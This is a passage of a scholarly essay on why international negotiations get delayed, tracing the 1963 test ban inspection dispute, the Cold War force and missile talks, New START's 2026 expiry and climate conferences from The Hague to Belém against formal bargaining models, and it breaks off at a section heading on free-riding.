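Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on December 19, 1962, that with the Cuban crisis over, they could settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on December 28 that there seemed to have been a misunderstanding and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten inspections.

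Each leader thought he had already made the important concession. Kennedy pointed out that the United States had come down from twelve to twenty inspections, and he had hoped for "an equivalent motion" from the Soviet side. Khrushchev answered on January 7 that he still considered inspections unnecessary and had accepted a quota only for the sake of agreement, which he called "a serious step in your direction." His quota of three was up from zero in November 1961, but it was the same number the Soviets had offered in 1959.

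Khrushchev and Kennedy also disagreed about who had proposed the "black boxes", which were sealed, unstaffed seismic stations. Khrushchev described them as a British idea that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had heard that they were a Soviet idea, and that the American scientists who had endorsed them spoke only for themselves. Khrushchev found inspections hard to accept, and Kennedy wrote that he was "not sure that I fully understand why this should be so."

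American and Soviet officials held ten private meetings between January 14 and 31, and British diplomats joined partway through. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and data on background noise, and discussed where to put the black boxes. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, three of the sites the Soviets chose in the United States were near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, all centers of American nuclear weapons work. The Soviet side then ended the private talks and returned to the larger conference in Geneva.

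The American demand later fell to seven. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984), a short letter written two decades afterward, gives this figure. The State Department's summary of the negotiations mentions no American figure below eight, so the evidence for seven is weaker than for the other numbers.

### The three questions applied to the test ban

The important expectations in this dispute were about the terms of the treaty, not about who would lead an arms race.

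| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What it expected | The Soviet figure would rise | Agreement on two or three inspections |
| What it thought the other side expected | A treaty, on better terms than those on offer | Agreement on two to four inspections |
| What the other side held out for | Two or three inspections, then none | Eight to ten inspections, then seven |

The American answers are better documented. When the private meetings ended, an official at the disarmament agency wrote a briefing note, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, for Secretary of State Dean Rusk to take to the President. The official described the Soviet move as a tactic to press the United States through the other countries at Geneva, and concluded that the Soviet government still wanted a test ban and was making "an effort to secure agreement on more favorable terms." Officials who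 believed this had good reason to stand firm and wait. Five months later Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections.

The evidence about what Khrushchev himself believed is weaker. Norman Cousins, an American editor who visited him in April 1963, later wrote that Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections and then found that the Americans wanted more. If so, he had used his political influence at home to win support for an offer he thought Washington would accept. But Cousins was reporting a private conversation from memory, and Khrushchev had an obvious interest in appearing wronged.

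The misunderstanding about Dean's words cannot explain the failure by itself. Kennedy corrected it nine days after Khrushchev wrote, and Khrushchev did not change his figure. From then on, each leader knew what the other was asking for, but not how much the other would concede. Each seems to have overestimated the other's willingness to change his figure. In the same years, the American embassy in Moscow complained that Soviet officials did not give "even a hint as to what they really look for from us" (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). This guesswork fits the models in which beliefs are not common knowledge better than it fits the models of open optimism.

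The sequence of offers also resembles a war of attrition, in which a concession encourages the other side to hold out for more. The Americans lowered their demand from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten, and later perhaps to seven. The Soviet offer then fell to zero. One case can't establish that the American concessions caused the Soviets to harden their position. If Cousins's account is accurate, Khrushchev may simply have been unwilling to risk embarrassment at home a second time.

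Even perfect knowledge might not have produced a complete ban. If the lowest number Kennedy could accept was seven and the highest Khrushchev could accept was three, no number suited both. If the side asking for eight to ten and the side offering two or three had made equal concessions, they would have met at about six, and Keniston and colleagues found that people often do meet halfway. Whether either leader would have signed at six depends on limits they did not disclose in their letters.

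### Whether domestic opposition would have blocked a complete ban

Some writers think that domestic opponents would have defeated a complete ban whatever the leaders believed about each other. Brac wrote that factions opposed to any compromise restrained both leaders. The evidence for this is good on the American side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Kennedy to resume testing in 1961, and American negotiators told Kuznetsov that Congress and the public would want some assurance against cheating. In August 1963, the month the three governments signed a more limited treaty, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests. The Joint Chiefs reported no major problems with a treaty that allowed those tests, but they could well have opposed one that banned them.

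Foster, the official responsible for the negotiations, publicly predicted that a test ban could be ratified. In a June 1963 interview, published in the Evening Star as *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*, he said that ratification "would be tough" but that "we could get a treaty through the Senate." He rejected predictions of the worst Senate fight since the League of Nations. The Senate approved the limited treaty, which still allowed underground tests, by 80 votes to 19. That was 14 votes more than the necessary two-thirds. But Foster was promoting his own agency's main project, and nobody knows how many of the 80 would have voted to end underground tests.

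Domestic opposition probably mainly affected the number of inspections. Each inspection that Kennedy gave up would have made ratification harder, so the Senate helped set the minimum that Dean was defending. If so, the opposition helps explain why the two governments' limits were so far apart, but not why each misjudged the other's limit.

Participants' recollections suggest that both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a treaty. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* that Kennedy was very disappointed not to get a complete ban. A member of the American party that flew to Moscow in July 1963 told the broadcaster WGBH that the President wanted a treaty and that "we thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty."

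### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

When the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, that he would permit no inspections. The negotiators turned to a draft that the United States and Britain had offered in August 1962, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They agreed on it in ten days. The treaty left out underground tests because the Americans insisted on inspections for those, and each side could agree to ban the rest without guessing what the other would accept.

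The two sides settled other disputes just as quickly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and Harriman played down the American wish for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Americans gave up a clause that allowed peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviet side accepted one that let a country withdraw. If linkage to these other issues had been holding up the treaty, the two sides would have found them harder to drop.

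Even the limited test ban treaty came late. Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Kennedy on September 28, 1962, that he preferred a ban on all tests but was also ready for a partial one. The Soviet government wanted the partial ban to come with a halt to underground tests, however, and the Americans would not accept an unverified halt. The two sides then spent ten months on the complete ban before signing a partial one, which both could have accepted in 1962 without the Soviet condition. Some of this delay came from each side hoping that the other would move on inspections.

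### The Vienna talks on conventional forces

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 about reducing their forces in central Europe, but never signed a treaty. NATO believed that the Pact had far more troops and wanted both alliances to reduce their troops to the same limit. The Pact at first proposed similar cuts on both sides, which would have preserved its advantage.

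In 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported that it had about 805,000 ground troops. NATO's estimate was at least 150,000 higher. In 1978 the Pact accepted the principle of a common ceiling of 700,000, but the alliances still disagreed about how many troops the Pact would have to withdraw to reach it. The number was about 105,000 by the Pact's count and at least 255,000 by NATO's.

The dispute over the number of Pact soldiers was a problem of private information and weak verification. Optimism about future bargaining power cannot explain it, because the two sides disagreed about the present. The Pact governments knew how many soldiers they had, while NATO had to estimate. The alliances may also have counted differently, since military units include guards, builders and others whom one army regards as soldiers and another does not. NATO could not tell whether a discrepancy came from different counting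 rules or from a lie.

The dispute over troop numbers was probably not the only obstacle. In December 1985 NATO offered to set it aside and begin with small reductions if the Pact accepted extensive inspections, but the talks still produced nothing. Perhaps the inspections were as great an obstacle as the dispute, but both sides may also have been content to keep talking. In the early 1970s Senator Mike Mansfield had repeatedly proposed large withdrawals of American troops from Europe, and the prospect of negotiated cuts gave the administration an argument against unilateral ones. Soviet troops in Eastern Europe helped to keep friendly governments in power. Each side therefore had some reason to prefer talks without a result to any treaty the other would accept.

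After fifteen years of argument in Vienna, the deadlock ended when Soviet policy changed. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 without waiting for an agreement. New talks opened in March 1989 and led to a treaty in November 1990, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. It helped that equipment is easier to count than soldiers. But the new talks succeeded mainly because Gorbachev, unlike earlier Soviet leaders, did not think the larger army was worth keeping.

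### Intermediate-range missiles

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a clearer example of a government refusing a proposal and later signing something very close to it. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the *zero option*, under which NATO would cancel its plan to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of similar range, including the new SS-20. The Soviet government refused because it would have had to destroy missiles it already had in exchange for NATO cancelling missiles that did not yet exist. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of weapons on both sides.

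One explanation is that NATO's firmness worked. Large protests in Western Europe gave Soviet leaders some reason to hope that NATO governments would cancel the deployment, so it made sense to wait. Once the missiles arrived in November 1983, that hope was gone and the Soviet Union had something to gain from mutual cuts. It eventually gave up 1,846 missiles, while the United States gave up 846.

The timing fits this explanation only in part. If optimism about European politics had been the main cause of delay, the Soviet position should have softened soon after the deployment. Instead, the Soviet delegation walked out, and the two governments did not resume nuclear arms talks until March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office. He tied an agreement on these missiles to limits on Reagan's planned missile defense, and the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 broke down over that link. He dropped the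 link in February 1987, and the treaty followed within ten months. The later part of the delay was therefore due to the link with missile defense.

In July 1982, Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, and Yuli Kvitsinsky, his Soviet counterpart, worked out a compromise during a walk in the mountains near Geneva. Each side would keep a limited number of missile launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the ballistic missile that most worried Moscow. Both governments rejected it. The two men had found terms that each thought worth recommending, which suggests that the difficulty lay with their superiors and that poor understanding between the negotiators was not the problem either.

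Firmness and Soviet politics probably both mattered, but the record of one negotiation cannot show how much each contributed. The deployment put American missiles in Europe whose removal Gorbachev could negotiate, but before he took power it had led the Soviets to walk out of the talks. Agreement took four years and a new Soviet leader, so 1987 alone does not prove that holding out works. A government that waits for a rival to concede may be waiting for the rival's leadership to change, which estimates of who is ahead will not help it predict.

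### What the archives leave out

Dean's letter is the most detailed account of his conversations with Kuznetsov. But he wrote it more than three months later, in answer to a public accusation, and hoped Foster would place it in the record of the Geneva conference, so he had strong reason to make his refusals sound emphatic. Foster's version, in which Dean said the United States had a small number in mind, makes a misunderstanding more plausible. A historian with only Dean's letter would probably conclude that Kuznetsov or Khrushchev had lied.

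Most of the evidence about Soviet expectations in the American papers comes from what Soviet officials chose to tell Americans, which seriously limits its use for determining whether each side judged the other correctly. Kuznetsov's own report on the November 7 meeting would be more useful than both American accounts together, because it would show what number he gave Moscow.

American officials also differed in what they knew and believed. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* concerns a discussion in which Kennedy was preparing a reply to Khrushchev's private letter. Kennedy asked Wiesner to suggest answers to Soviet criticisms of the American position on a test ban, but didn't tell him that the criticisms came from Khrushchev. A memorandum by Wiesner from that week would be good evidence of what he thought, but he would have written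 it without a fact that Kennedy had.

Historians can learn little from some offers about what a government expected to sign. In 1962 Britain proposed a plan with fewer inspections than the American one. According to the State Department summary, Kennedy was fairly sure that the Soviet Union would reject the British plan, and he considered going along with it so that the Soviet side would take the blame. Someone who saw only the public record could have mistaken such a move for a sign that the Americans thought agreement was near.

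Memoirs and interviews fill some gaps, but they need checking. ADST's *Alexander Akalovsky* (2009) is a long interview from 2000 with the aide who attended both of Dean's meetings. He dated the German bombing of Belgrade, which he had lived through, first to April and later, wrongly, to June 1941, so he could also have misremembered a number that a diplomat mentioned. Other participants had a case to make. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the disarmament agency, draws on that experience in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* to show how useful such an agency can be. Scholarly histories are not fully independent of the participants either. Jacobson and Stein thank Wiesner and other officials for reading parts of their manuscript. Wiesner acknowledged the limits of his own knowledge when he was asked in 1986 why the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and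 called his answer "all conjecture".

Failed talks usually leave fewer records than successful ones. A treaty leads to ratification hearings, anniversary conferences and interviews with its negotiators, while officials who fail have less reason to commemorate their work and sometimes have a reason to keep their papers closed. Talks that never began may leave almost no records, which is part of the selection effect that Fearon described. The inspection dispute is well documented partly because the same officials signed the limited treaty a few months later, and historians of that treaty had to explain what it left out. Archives may therefore overrepresent disputes that were close to a solution, and so make misunderstandings seem more important than they are, since misunderstandings matter most when the two sides are already close.

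### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

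Both governments said they wanted to negotiate a replacement. In the week of the expiry, their officials met in the United Arab Emirates and agreed that talks needed to start quickly, as Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported. They also restored a military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement about what a new treaty should contain.

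Russia and the United States made little progress in the months that followed. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's end in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On September 28 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

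Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in January that "if it expires, it expires" and that "we'll do a better agreement", which sounds like optimism about bargaining. But other American statements point to a preference for no treaty over a treaty with Russia alone. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed it. He called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). On that view, the deal Putin offered had no surplus, whatever either side expected to happen next.

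The demand for more parties creates further difficulties. Russia responded that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France, and China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Fox News cites a projection that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. A country whose arsenal is growing that fast can expect a stronger position in later talks, so it has reason to wait even if it judges the other two governments' expectations perfectly. American officials' public statements cannot show whether they understood this and asked for Chinese participation anyway, or believed that China would give in.

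## Climate talks: surveys of negotiators and the conference record

Governments have negotiated on climate change under the same United Nations convention since 1992, and they hold a large conference nearly every year. These talks have one advantage over arms control for studying delay, because researchers have questioned negotiators during the bargaining. The conferences work by consensus, so a few determined countries can hold up a text that almost every other country would sign.

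### Fair shares with and without country names

Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, asked students at one American and one Chinese university how a rich, slow-growing party and a poorer, fast-growing one should share the cost of solving a common problem. The 332 Americans and 292 Chinese each moved a slider until the division looked fair to them, while graphs showed how it would affect both parties' incomes.

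The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three versions. In the first, the parties were the United States and China and the problem was climate change. In the second, they were "Country A" and "Country B", with a different environmental problem. The third was about two neighboring farmers. The economic consequences were the same in all three.

When the countries were named, the American students thought China should bear 41.7% of the cost, and the Chinese students thought it should bear 26.3%. When the countries were labeled A and B, the answers were 33.9% and 33.6%. The gap of 15 percentage points nearly disappeared once the students could no longer tell which side was theirs, so it did not come from different cultural ideas of fairness. Americans who called themselves very patriotic favored their own country more, and Democrats favored it less.

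Kriss and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen American and a randomly chosen Chinese student gave compatible answers, so that they could agree without either accepting less than they thought fair. If the two groups had identical opinions, half of the pairs would be compatible. The figures imply that about 27% were compatible in the version with real names, and nearly 48% in the version with A and B.

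The students received a fixed payment whatever they answered, never bargained with anyone, and did not say how they thought students in the other country would answer. The result resembles that of the mock lawsuit, in which people who knew their role saw the same file differently, but it concerns what people think is fair, not what they expect to get. A gap of 15 points blocks a treaty only if governments would rather have no treaty than one they consider unfair.

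### Which fairness rules negotiators expect others to defend

Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, came closer to that question. In 2004 they sent a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. It described four rules for sharing the burden:

- Every country receives emission rights in proportion to its population.
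- Every country cuts its current emissions by the same percentage.
- Countries share the cost in proportion to their emissions (polluter pays).
- Countries share the cost in proportion to their national income (ability to pay).

Respondents said how strongly they expected each bloc to support each rule within the next 20 years. The researchers separately projected what each rule would cost each bloc in 2020. The table gives the share of respondents who expected high or very high support.

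| Bloc | Equal rights per person | Equal percentage cuts | Polluter pays | Ability to pay | Rule with the lowest projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 40% | 51% | 78% | 56% | Polluter pays |
| Developing countries, including China | 60% | 29% | 61% | 66% | Equal rights per person |
| United States | 36% | 61% | 41% | 30% | Ability to pay |

For the EU, the more a rule would cost, the less support respondents expected. The United States fits this pattern less well, because respondents expected it to give the least support to the rule that would cost it least. The estimated cost of that rule was low only because it assumed that developing countries would grow fast until 2020, and respondents may have been thinking of incomes in 2004. Across all four rules, Lange and colleagues still found that higher costs went with lower expected support from the EU, the United States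 and Russia. They found no clear link for the developing countries, a bloc that includes both China and states with much poorer prospects.

Respondents were then asked why each bloc defended the rule that mattered most to it. Of those from developing countries, 75% said that material self-interest played an important role in their own bloc's choice, while 97% of those from the EU said this about the developing countries. Respondents from developing countries were likewise more likely to see self-interest behind the EU's position (71%) than those from the EU were (52%).

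This difference could easily cause a deadlock. A negotiator who thinks the other side's talk of fairness is tactical will expect them to drop it under pressure. If the other side means it, the pressure will not work, and the first negotiator will have waited for nothing. The evidence for the bias toward one's own bloc is moderate, because the bias lost statistical significance when Lange and colleagues used another method, which they considered less reliable. Very few respondents lived in the United States or Russia, so the survey provides almost no evidence of how Americans and Russians saw their own governments' motives.

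### How negotiators treated new forecasts

In the model of *Waiting to Persuade*, each side holds out because it expects new evidence to change the other's mind. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues examine how much climate negotiators do change their minds. They interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris conference. More than half were negotiators, and eight of them led their delegations.

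Each person first gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100. The median probability for warming of less than 2°C was 8%. The interviewers then described a path of future emissions, showed the range of temperatures that climate models predicted for it, and asked for the probabilities again, this time assuming that path.

About 19% of the policymakers in Paris adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers. Another 61% moved toward the forecast, but most stayed closer to their own first estimate. Active negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers. When asked the same questions, 140 European business students started from similar estimates but moved further toward the forecast. Showing the policymakers each model's prediction as well as the range brought their answers closer to the forecast, but it made no difference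 to the students' answers.

The result may not reflect what negotiators believe. They may have hesitated to give a number that conflicted with their country's position, or they may have doubted that emissions would follow the path described and answered a different question from the one asked. But if it does reflect their beliefs, it affects how long it is worth waiting. As in that model, two sides should sign early if they know each other to be this firm, but will wait too long if each thinks that only the other is open to evidence. Bosetti and colleagues did not ask about other delegations, so their results cannot show which of these describes Paris.

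The 8% figure comes from the same conference that produced an agreement to keep warming "well below 2°C". Many of the people who negotiated the agreement evidently thought this would not happen, so a government's signature on a treaty is weak evidence of what it expects the treaty to achieve.

### What Americans and Chinese think the other country believes

Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, measured second-order beliefs directly. Between 2014 and 2016 they ran or joined six surveys, including two of the American public (1,815 and 2,073 people), one of the Chinese public (1,659) and one of 1,054 scholars of international relations. They asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Global warming is happening" and what percentage of Americans or Chinese would agree.

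Two errors appeared almost everywhere. People thought their own opinion was more common than those who disagreed with them thought it was. On average, even people who accepted that the climate was warming underestimated how many others did. In China 98% of respondents accepted it, but Americans thought acceptance was lower in China than in the United States. A small survey of congressional staff, whose job is to know what voters think, found the same errors.

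Mildenberger and Tingley also asked about the climate accord that the United States and China announced in November 2014. The United States promised to cut its emissions by 26% by 2025, and China promised to stop its emissions from growing by 2030 and get 20% of its energy from clean sources. Among Americans, 64% expected their own country to keep its promise, and 47% expected China to. Among the scholars, the figures were 48% and 37%. The United States missed its goal, and China had almost reached its clean energy goal by 2024.

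In an experiment, Mildenberger and Tingley told a random group of Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed in global warming. Support for the accord rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers attribute nearly 40% of this rise to a change in what people thought the Chinese expected of their own government, although the effects they report, 0.09 out of 0.35, amount to about a quarter. The change was small either way, and it was an effect on voters, whereas a diplomat would already have known the figure or could have found it out.

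These misjudgments run in the opposite direction from those usually discussed in connection with stubborn bargaining. Americans did not expect China to concede. They underestimated how much the Chinese cared about the problem, and a low estimate of the other side's concern is a reason to do less oneself, not to hold out for better terms. In terms of the three questions about beliefs, A underestimated B's willingness and could have missed an available agreement.

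None of the four research teams asked anyone what the other side would concede. Lange and colleagues came closest, but they did not ask how far a bloc would retreat from the rules it defended. To test whether negotiators misjudge each other, a researcher would have to ask each delegation before a conference for the worst terms it would accept and the worst terms it thinks the others would accept. Delegations would have obvious reasons to refuse, though some might answer if the survey were sealed for ten years.

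### The Hague, 2000

The only evidence of what governments expected of each other at the conferences themselves is their offers, their public statements and the occasional leak. In November 2000 they met in The Hague to settle the rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. The United States wanted credit toward its target for the carbon its forests and farmland absorbed. Its emissions had risen well above the Kyoto limit, so without these credits it would have had to make deep cuts or buy permits abroad. Most EU governments saw the credits as a way to avoid real cuts.

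The American delegation lowered its claim during the last days. On the final night John Prescott, Britain's deputy prime minister, worked out a compromise with the Americans, but other EU ministers rejected it. Governments suspended the conference instead of formally ending it. Officials from both sides met in Ottawa two weeks later and again failed to agree.

The suspension suggests that both sides expected another chance on terms at least as good. If so, the Europeans were wrong. Florida was still counting votes in the presidential election while the ministers met, and George W. Bush, who won, rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. A European minister who thought Al Gore would become president had some reason to wait, as in the models of bargaining before an election, but there is no good public evidence of what the ministers thought about the Florida result.

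In July 2001 the remaining governments reached an agreement in Bonn, and the EU gave way on forest credits. The protocol could take effect only if the countries ratifying it accounted for at least 55% of rich countries' 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36%, so after it left, the protocol needed Russia and could lose almost no one else. Japan received forest credits of up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, more than half of the cut it had promised. The EU had accepted much of what it refused the United States the previous November, because the remaining countries' support now mattered more.

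The European ministers may not have lost much by turning down Prescott's compromise. In 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries, and Kyoto set none. The Senate would probably have rejected the treaty even with the forest credits, and the ministers may have understood this better than Prescott did.

### Copenhagen, 2009

The main dispute in Copenhagen was about China and other large developing countries. The United States wanted outsiders to be able to check the emission cuts those countries made at home. China regarded this as an intrusion and wanted to keep Kyoto's division between rich countries with binding targets and developing countries without them.

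Each side made offers that depended on the other moving first. The EU had promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if others made comparable efforts. On the second-to-last day, Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020 if China accepted some form of checking. These offers make sense only if the EU and the United States thought the others might respond. The United States got part of what it asked for on the final evening, when President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on "international consultations and analysis" of developing countries' reports. The EU never judged the others' efforts sufficient and kept its target at 20%.

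The result was the Copenhagen Accord, a short text without binding targets. Because a few countries objected, the full conference only took note of the accord instead of adopting it. Mark Lynas, a British writer who sat in the leaders' meeting with the Maldives delegation, wrote that China had insisted on removing the rich countries' own target of an 80% cut by 2050, and that Angela Merkel was furious that they could not even state it. If his account is right, the Europeans had not foreseen this objection. But Lynas was himself angry with China, and Chinese officials rejected the blame.

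The American side had more information than most. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the National Security Agency had reported on China's coordination with India before the conference and had obtained details of a Danish plan to rescue the talks. This intelligence did not produce a binding treaty, but it may have helped the Americans see how little China would accept and so settle for the Accord.

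Carbon permit prices give a rare measure of what people expected from the talks. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, note that the price of an EU emission permit fell by 21% during 2009, as a satisfactory agreement looked less and less likely, and dropped by 9% immediately after the Copenhagen Accord. The recession explains some of the fall over the year, but probably not the sudden drop just after the conference. Until then, traders apparently still saw some chance of an agreement that would make the EU tighten its limits. They may have known less than the negotiators, however.

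A year later, in Cancún, the full conference adopted most of the Accord's contents, including the consultations that China had resisted. The terms had hardly changed, but by then governments had seen what China and the United States would accept from each other, and many feared that a second failure would discredit the talks.

### Paris, 2015

By the Paris conference, governments had stopped trying to negotiate each other's emission targets. Each country chose its own, and nearly all had published theirs before the conference opened. The joint announcement by the United States and China a year earlier had already shown that the two largest emitters would take part. Negotiators in Paris therefore did not have to guess how large a cut most other countries would offer.

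The remaining disputes were over legal force, the difference between rich and poor countries, and money. American negotiators could not accept a binding emission target, because a treaty with one would have had to go to the Senate. On the last afternoon, they found that the final draft said rich countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets where they had expected "should", and they would not accept the text until the organizers changed the word. Vulnerable countries wanted recognition of the damage climate change was doing to them, and they got an article on it, along with a statement that the article gave them no claim to compensation.

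The other delegations already knew about the Senate, so the most important limit on the American side was close to common knowledge, and the negotiators designed the agreement around it. As a result, the pledges fell short of the agreement's goal. Bosetti and colleagues cite estimates from the time that the pledges would lead to warming of between 2.7°C and 3.5°C.

### Baku, Belém and Antalya

At Baku in November 2024, the dispute was about how much money rich countries would raise each year for developing ones. Developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion. Rich countries did not name a figure until the last scheduled day, when they offered $250 billion a year by 2035. Delegates from the poorest countries and from small island states walked out of a meeting the next day. Early on November 24, the conference adopted a goal of at least $300 billion and called on everyone to work toward $1.3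 trillion from all public and private sources. India's delegate protested that the presidency had pushed the decision through before she could speak.

Several theories of the deadline effect could explain why the donors held back their figure until the end. They may have hoped that the developing countries would lower their demand first, or they may have gained nothing by offering earlier, and they also had to agree among themselves. The developing countries' decision to accept is easier to explain. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election six days before the conference began, so nobody could expect a better American offer in the next four years. This removed the developing countries' main reason to refuse, which was optimism about later talks. Some campaigners still argued that no deal was better than this one.

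More than 80 countries went to the next conference, at Belém in November 2025, in favor of a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Russia and others refused. The EU threatened to leave without an agreement but accepted a text that did not mention fossil fuels, and the Brazilian presidency promised to draw up a plan outside the formal talks. The conference also called for finance for adaptation to at least triple by 2035. Optimism seems unlikely to explain the oil exporters' refusal. They would have lost from the plan however long the talks lasted, so for them there was probably no surplus to divide. The United States sent no official delegation. In January 2026 it left the Paris Agreement for the second time and announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention.

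Australia and Turkey both wanted to host the 2026 climate conference, and for about three years neither would withdraw. If they had not agreed, the conference would have gone to Bonn, which neither wanted. In the last days of the talks at Belém, they agreed that Turkey would host the conference in Antalya and an Australian minister would lead the negotiations. The deadlock looks like a war of attrition that a deadline ended. Either country could have proposed the same compromise years earlier, since the right to host turned out to be divisible.

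### How expected talks change behavior today

In most of the models so far, waiting only shrinks the surplus. Beccherle and Tirole showed that waiting can also change what governments do in the meantime. In their model, two regions set their own environmental policies in the first period and negotiate over emissions in the second. Each region gets its disagreement outcome plus a share of the surplus, and the share depends on its bargaining power. A region can therefore gain in the talks by making its own disagreement outcome better or the other region's worse.

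Suppose an agreement next year would leave countries A and B with 100 between them, and each would get 30 without one. The surplus is 40, and with equal bargaining power each gets 50. But this year A can build coal plants that will go on polluting if the talks fail. The plants would reduce what B gets without an agreement to 20 and leave A's 30 unchanged. They would also cost money to clean up, so the total under an agreement would fall to 96. The surplus would then be 46, with A getting 53 and B 43. B can do the same. If both build, each would get 20 without an agreement, the total under one would be 92, and each would get 46. Whatever the other does, each gains by building, but if both build, both are worse off than if neither had.

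Beccherle and Tirole call this the *brinkmanship effect*. It is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power, because such a region captures most of any increase in the surplus. A weak region has another reason to neglect early cuts, which they call *effort rebalancing*. Its payoff depends mainly on how it would fare if the talks failed, and clean investment is worth less to it in that case because it would pollute more. A third effect arises if each extra tonne of emissions does more harm than the last. A region that commits itself to high emissions then makes further pollution more damaging for everyone, which leads the others to cut more.

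In the model, late talks always lead to higher emissions after the agreement than early talks do. For some costs of green investment, emissions end up higher than if the regions had never negotiated. Small countries behave the same way despite having little bargaining power, because nearly all the harm from their pollution falls on others.

A government in climate talks can make its threat to pollute believable by selling emission permits today for use after the talks. It will already have the money from those permits, so if the talks fail, it will care less about keeping the price up and will issue more. Beccherle and Tirole therefore advised governments that cannot yet agree on an ambitious treaty to at least agree to limit such advance sales.

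Neither region in this model is optimistic, and both foresee the terms correctly. Beccherle and Tirole take the delay as given, though they mention possible causes, such as a hostile government in one region or missing systems of measurement. In their model, even a delay with an innocent cause can do a lot of harm. If A and B expect to negotiate about AI in two years, each may build more data centres than it would otherwise want, so that the other has more to fear if the talks fail.

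Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, studied the opposite kind of early move, in which one country commits to large emissions cuts before the talks. They found that when countries do not know each other's costs of reducing emissions, such a commitment makes an efficient agreement less likely because it leaves the countries less to gain by cooperating.

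For example, suppose A wants to pay B to close its coal plants. Closing them would cost B either 20 or 60, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If the closure is worth 110 to A, offering 60 gains A 50 for certain, while offering 20 gains it 90 half the time, or 45 on average. A therefore offers 60, and B always accepts. But if A has already cut its own emissions so far that B's closure is worth only 90 to it, offering 60 gains A 30, while offering 20 gains it 35 on average. A therefore offers 20, and half the time B refuses, even though the closure is worth more to A than it would cost B.

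Beccherle and Tirole worry that governments do too little before the talks, while Konrad and Thum worry that doing more makes the talks more likely to fail. The two results are compatible, because Beccherle and Tirole assume that there will be an agreement and ask how good it will be. But together the results make it hard to say whether a government should restrain itself first. Neither model includes the possibility that early restraint changes what others believe about a government's intentions, which is the effect that advocates of leading by example mostly have in mind.

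### Free-riding without optimism

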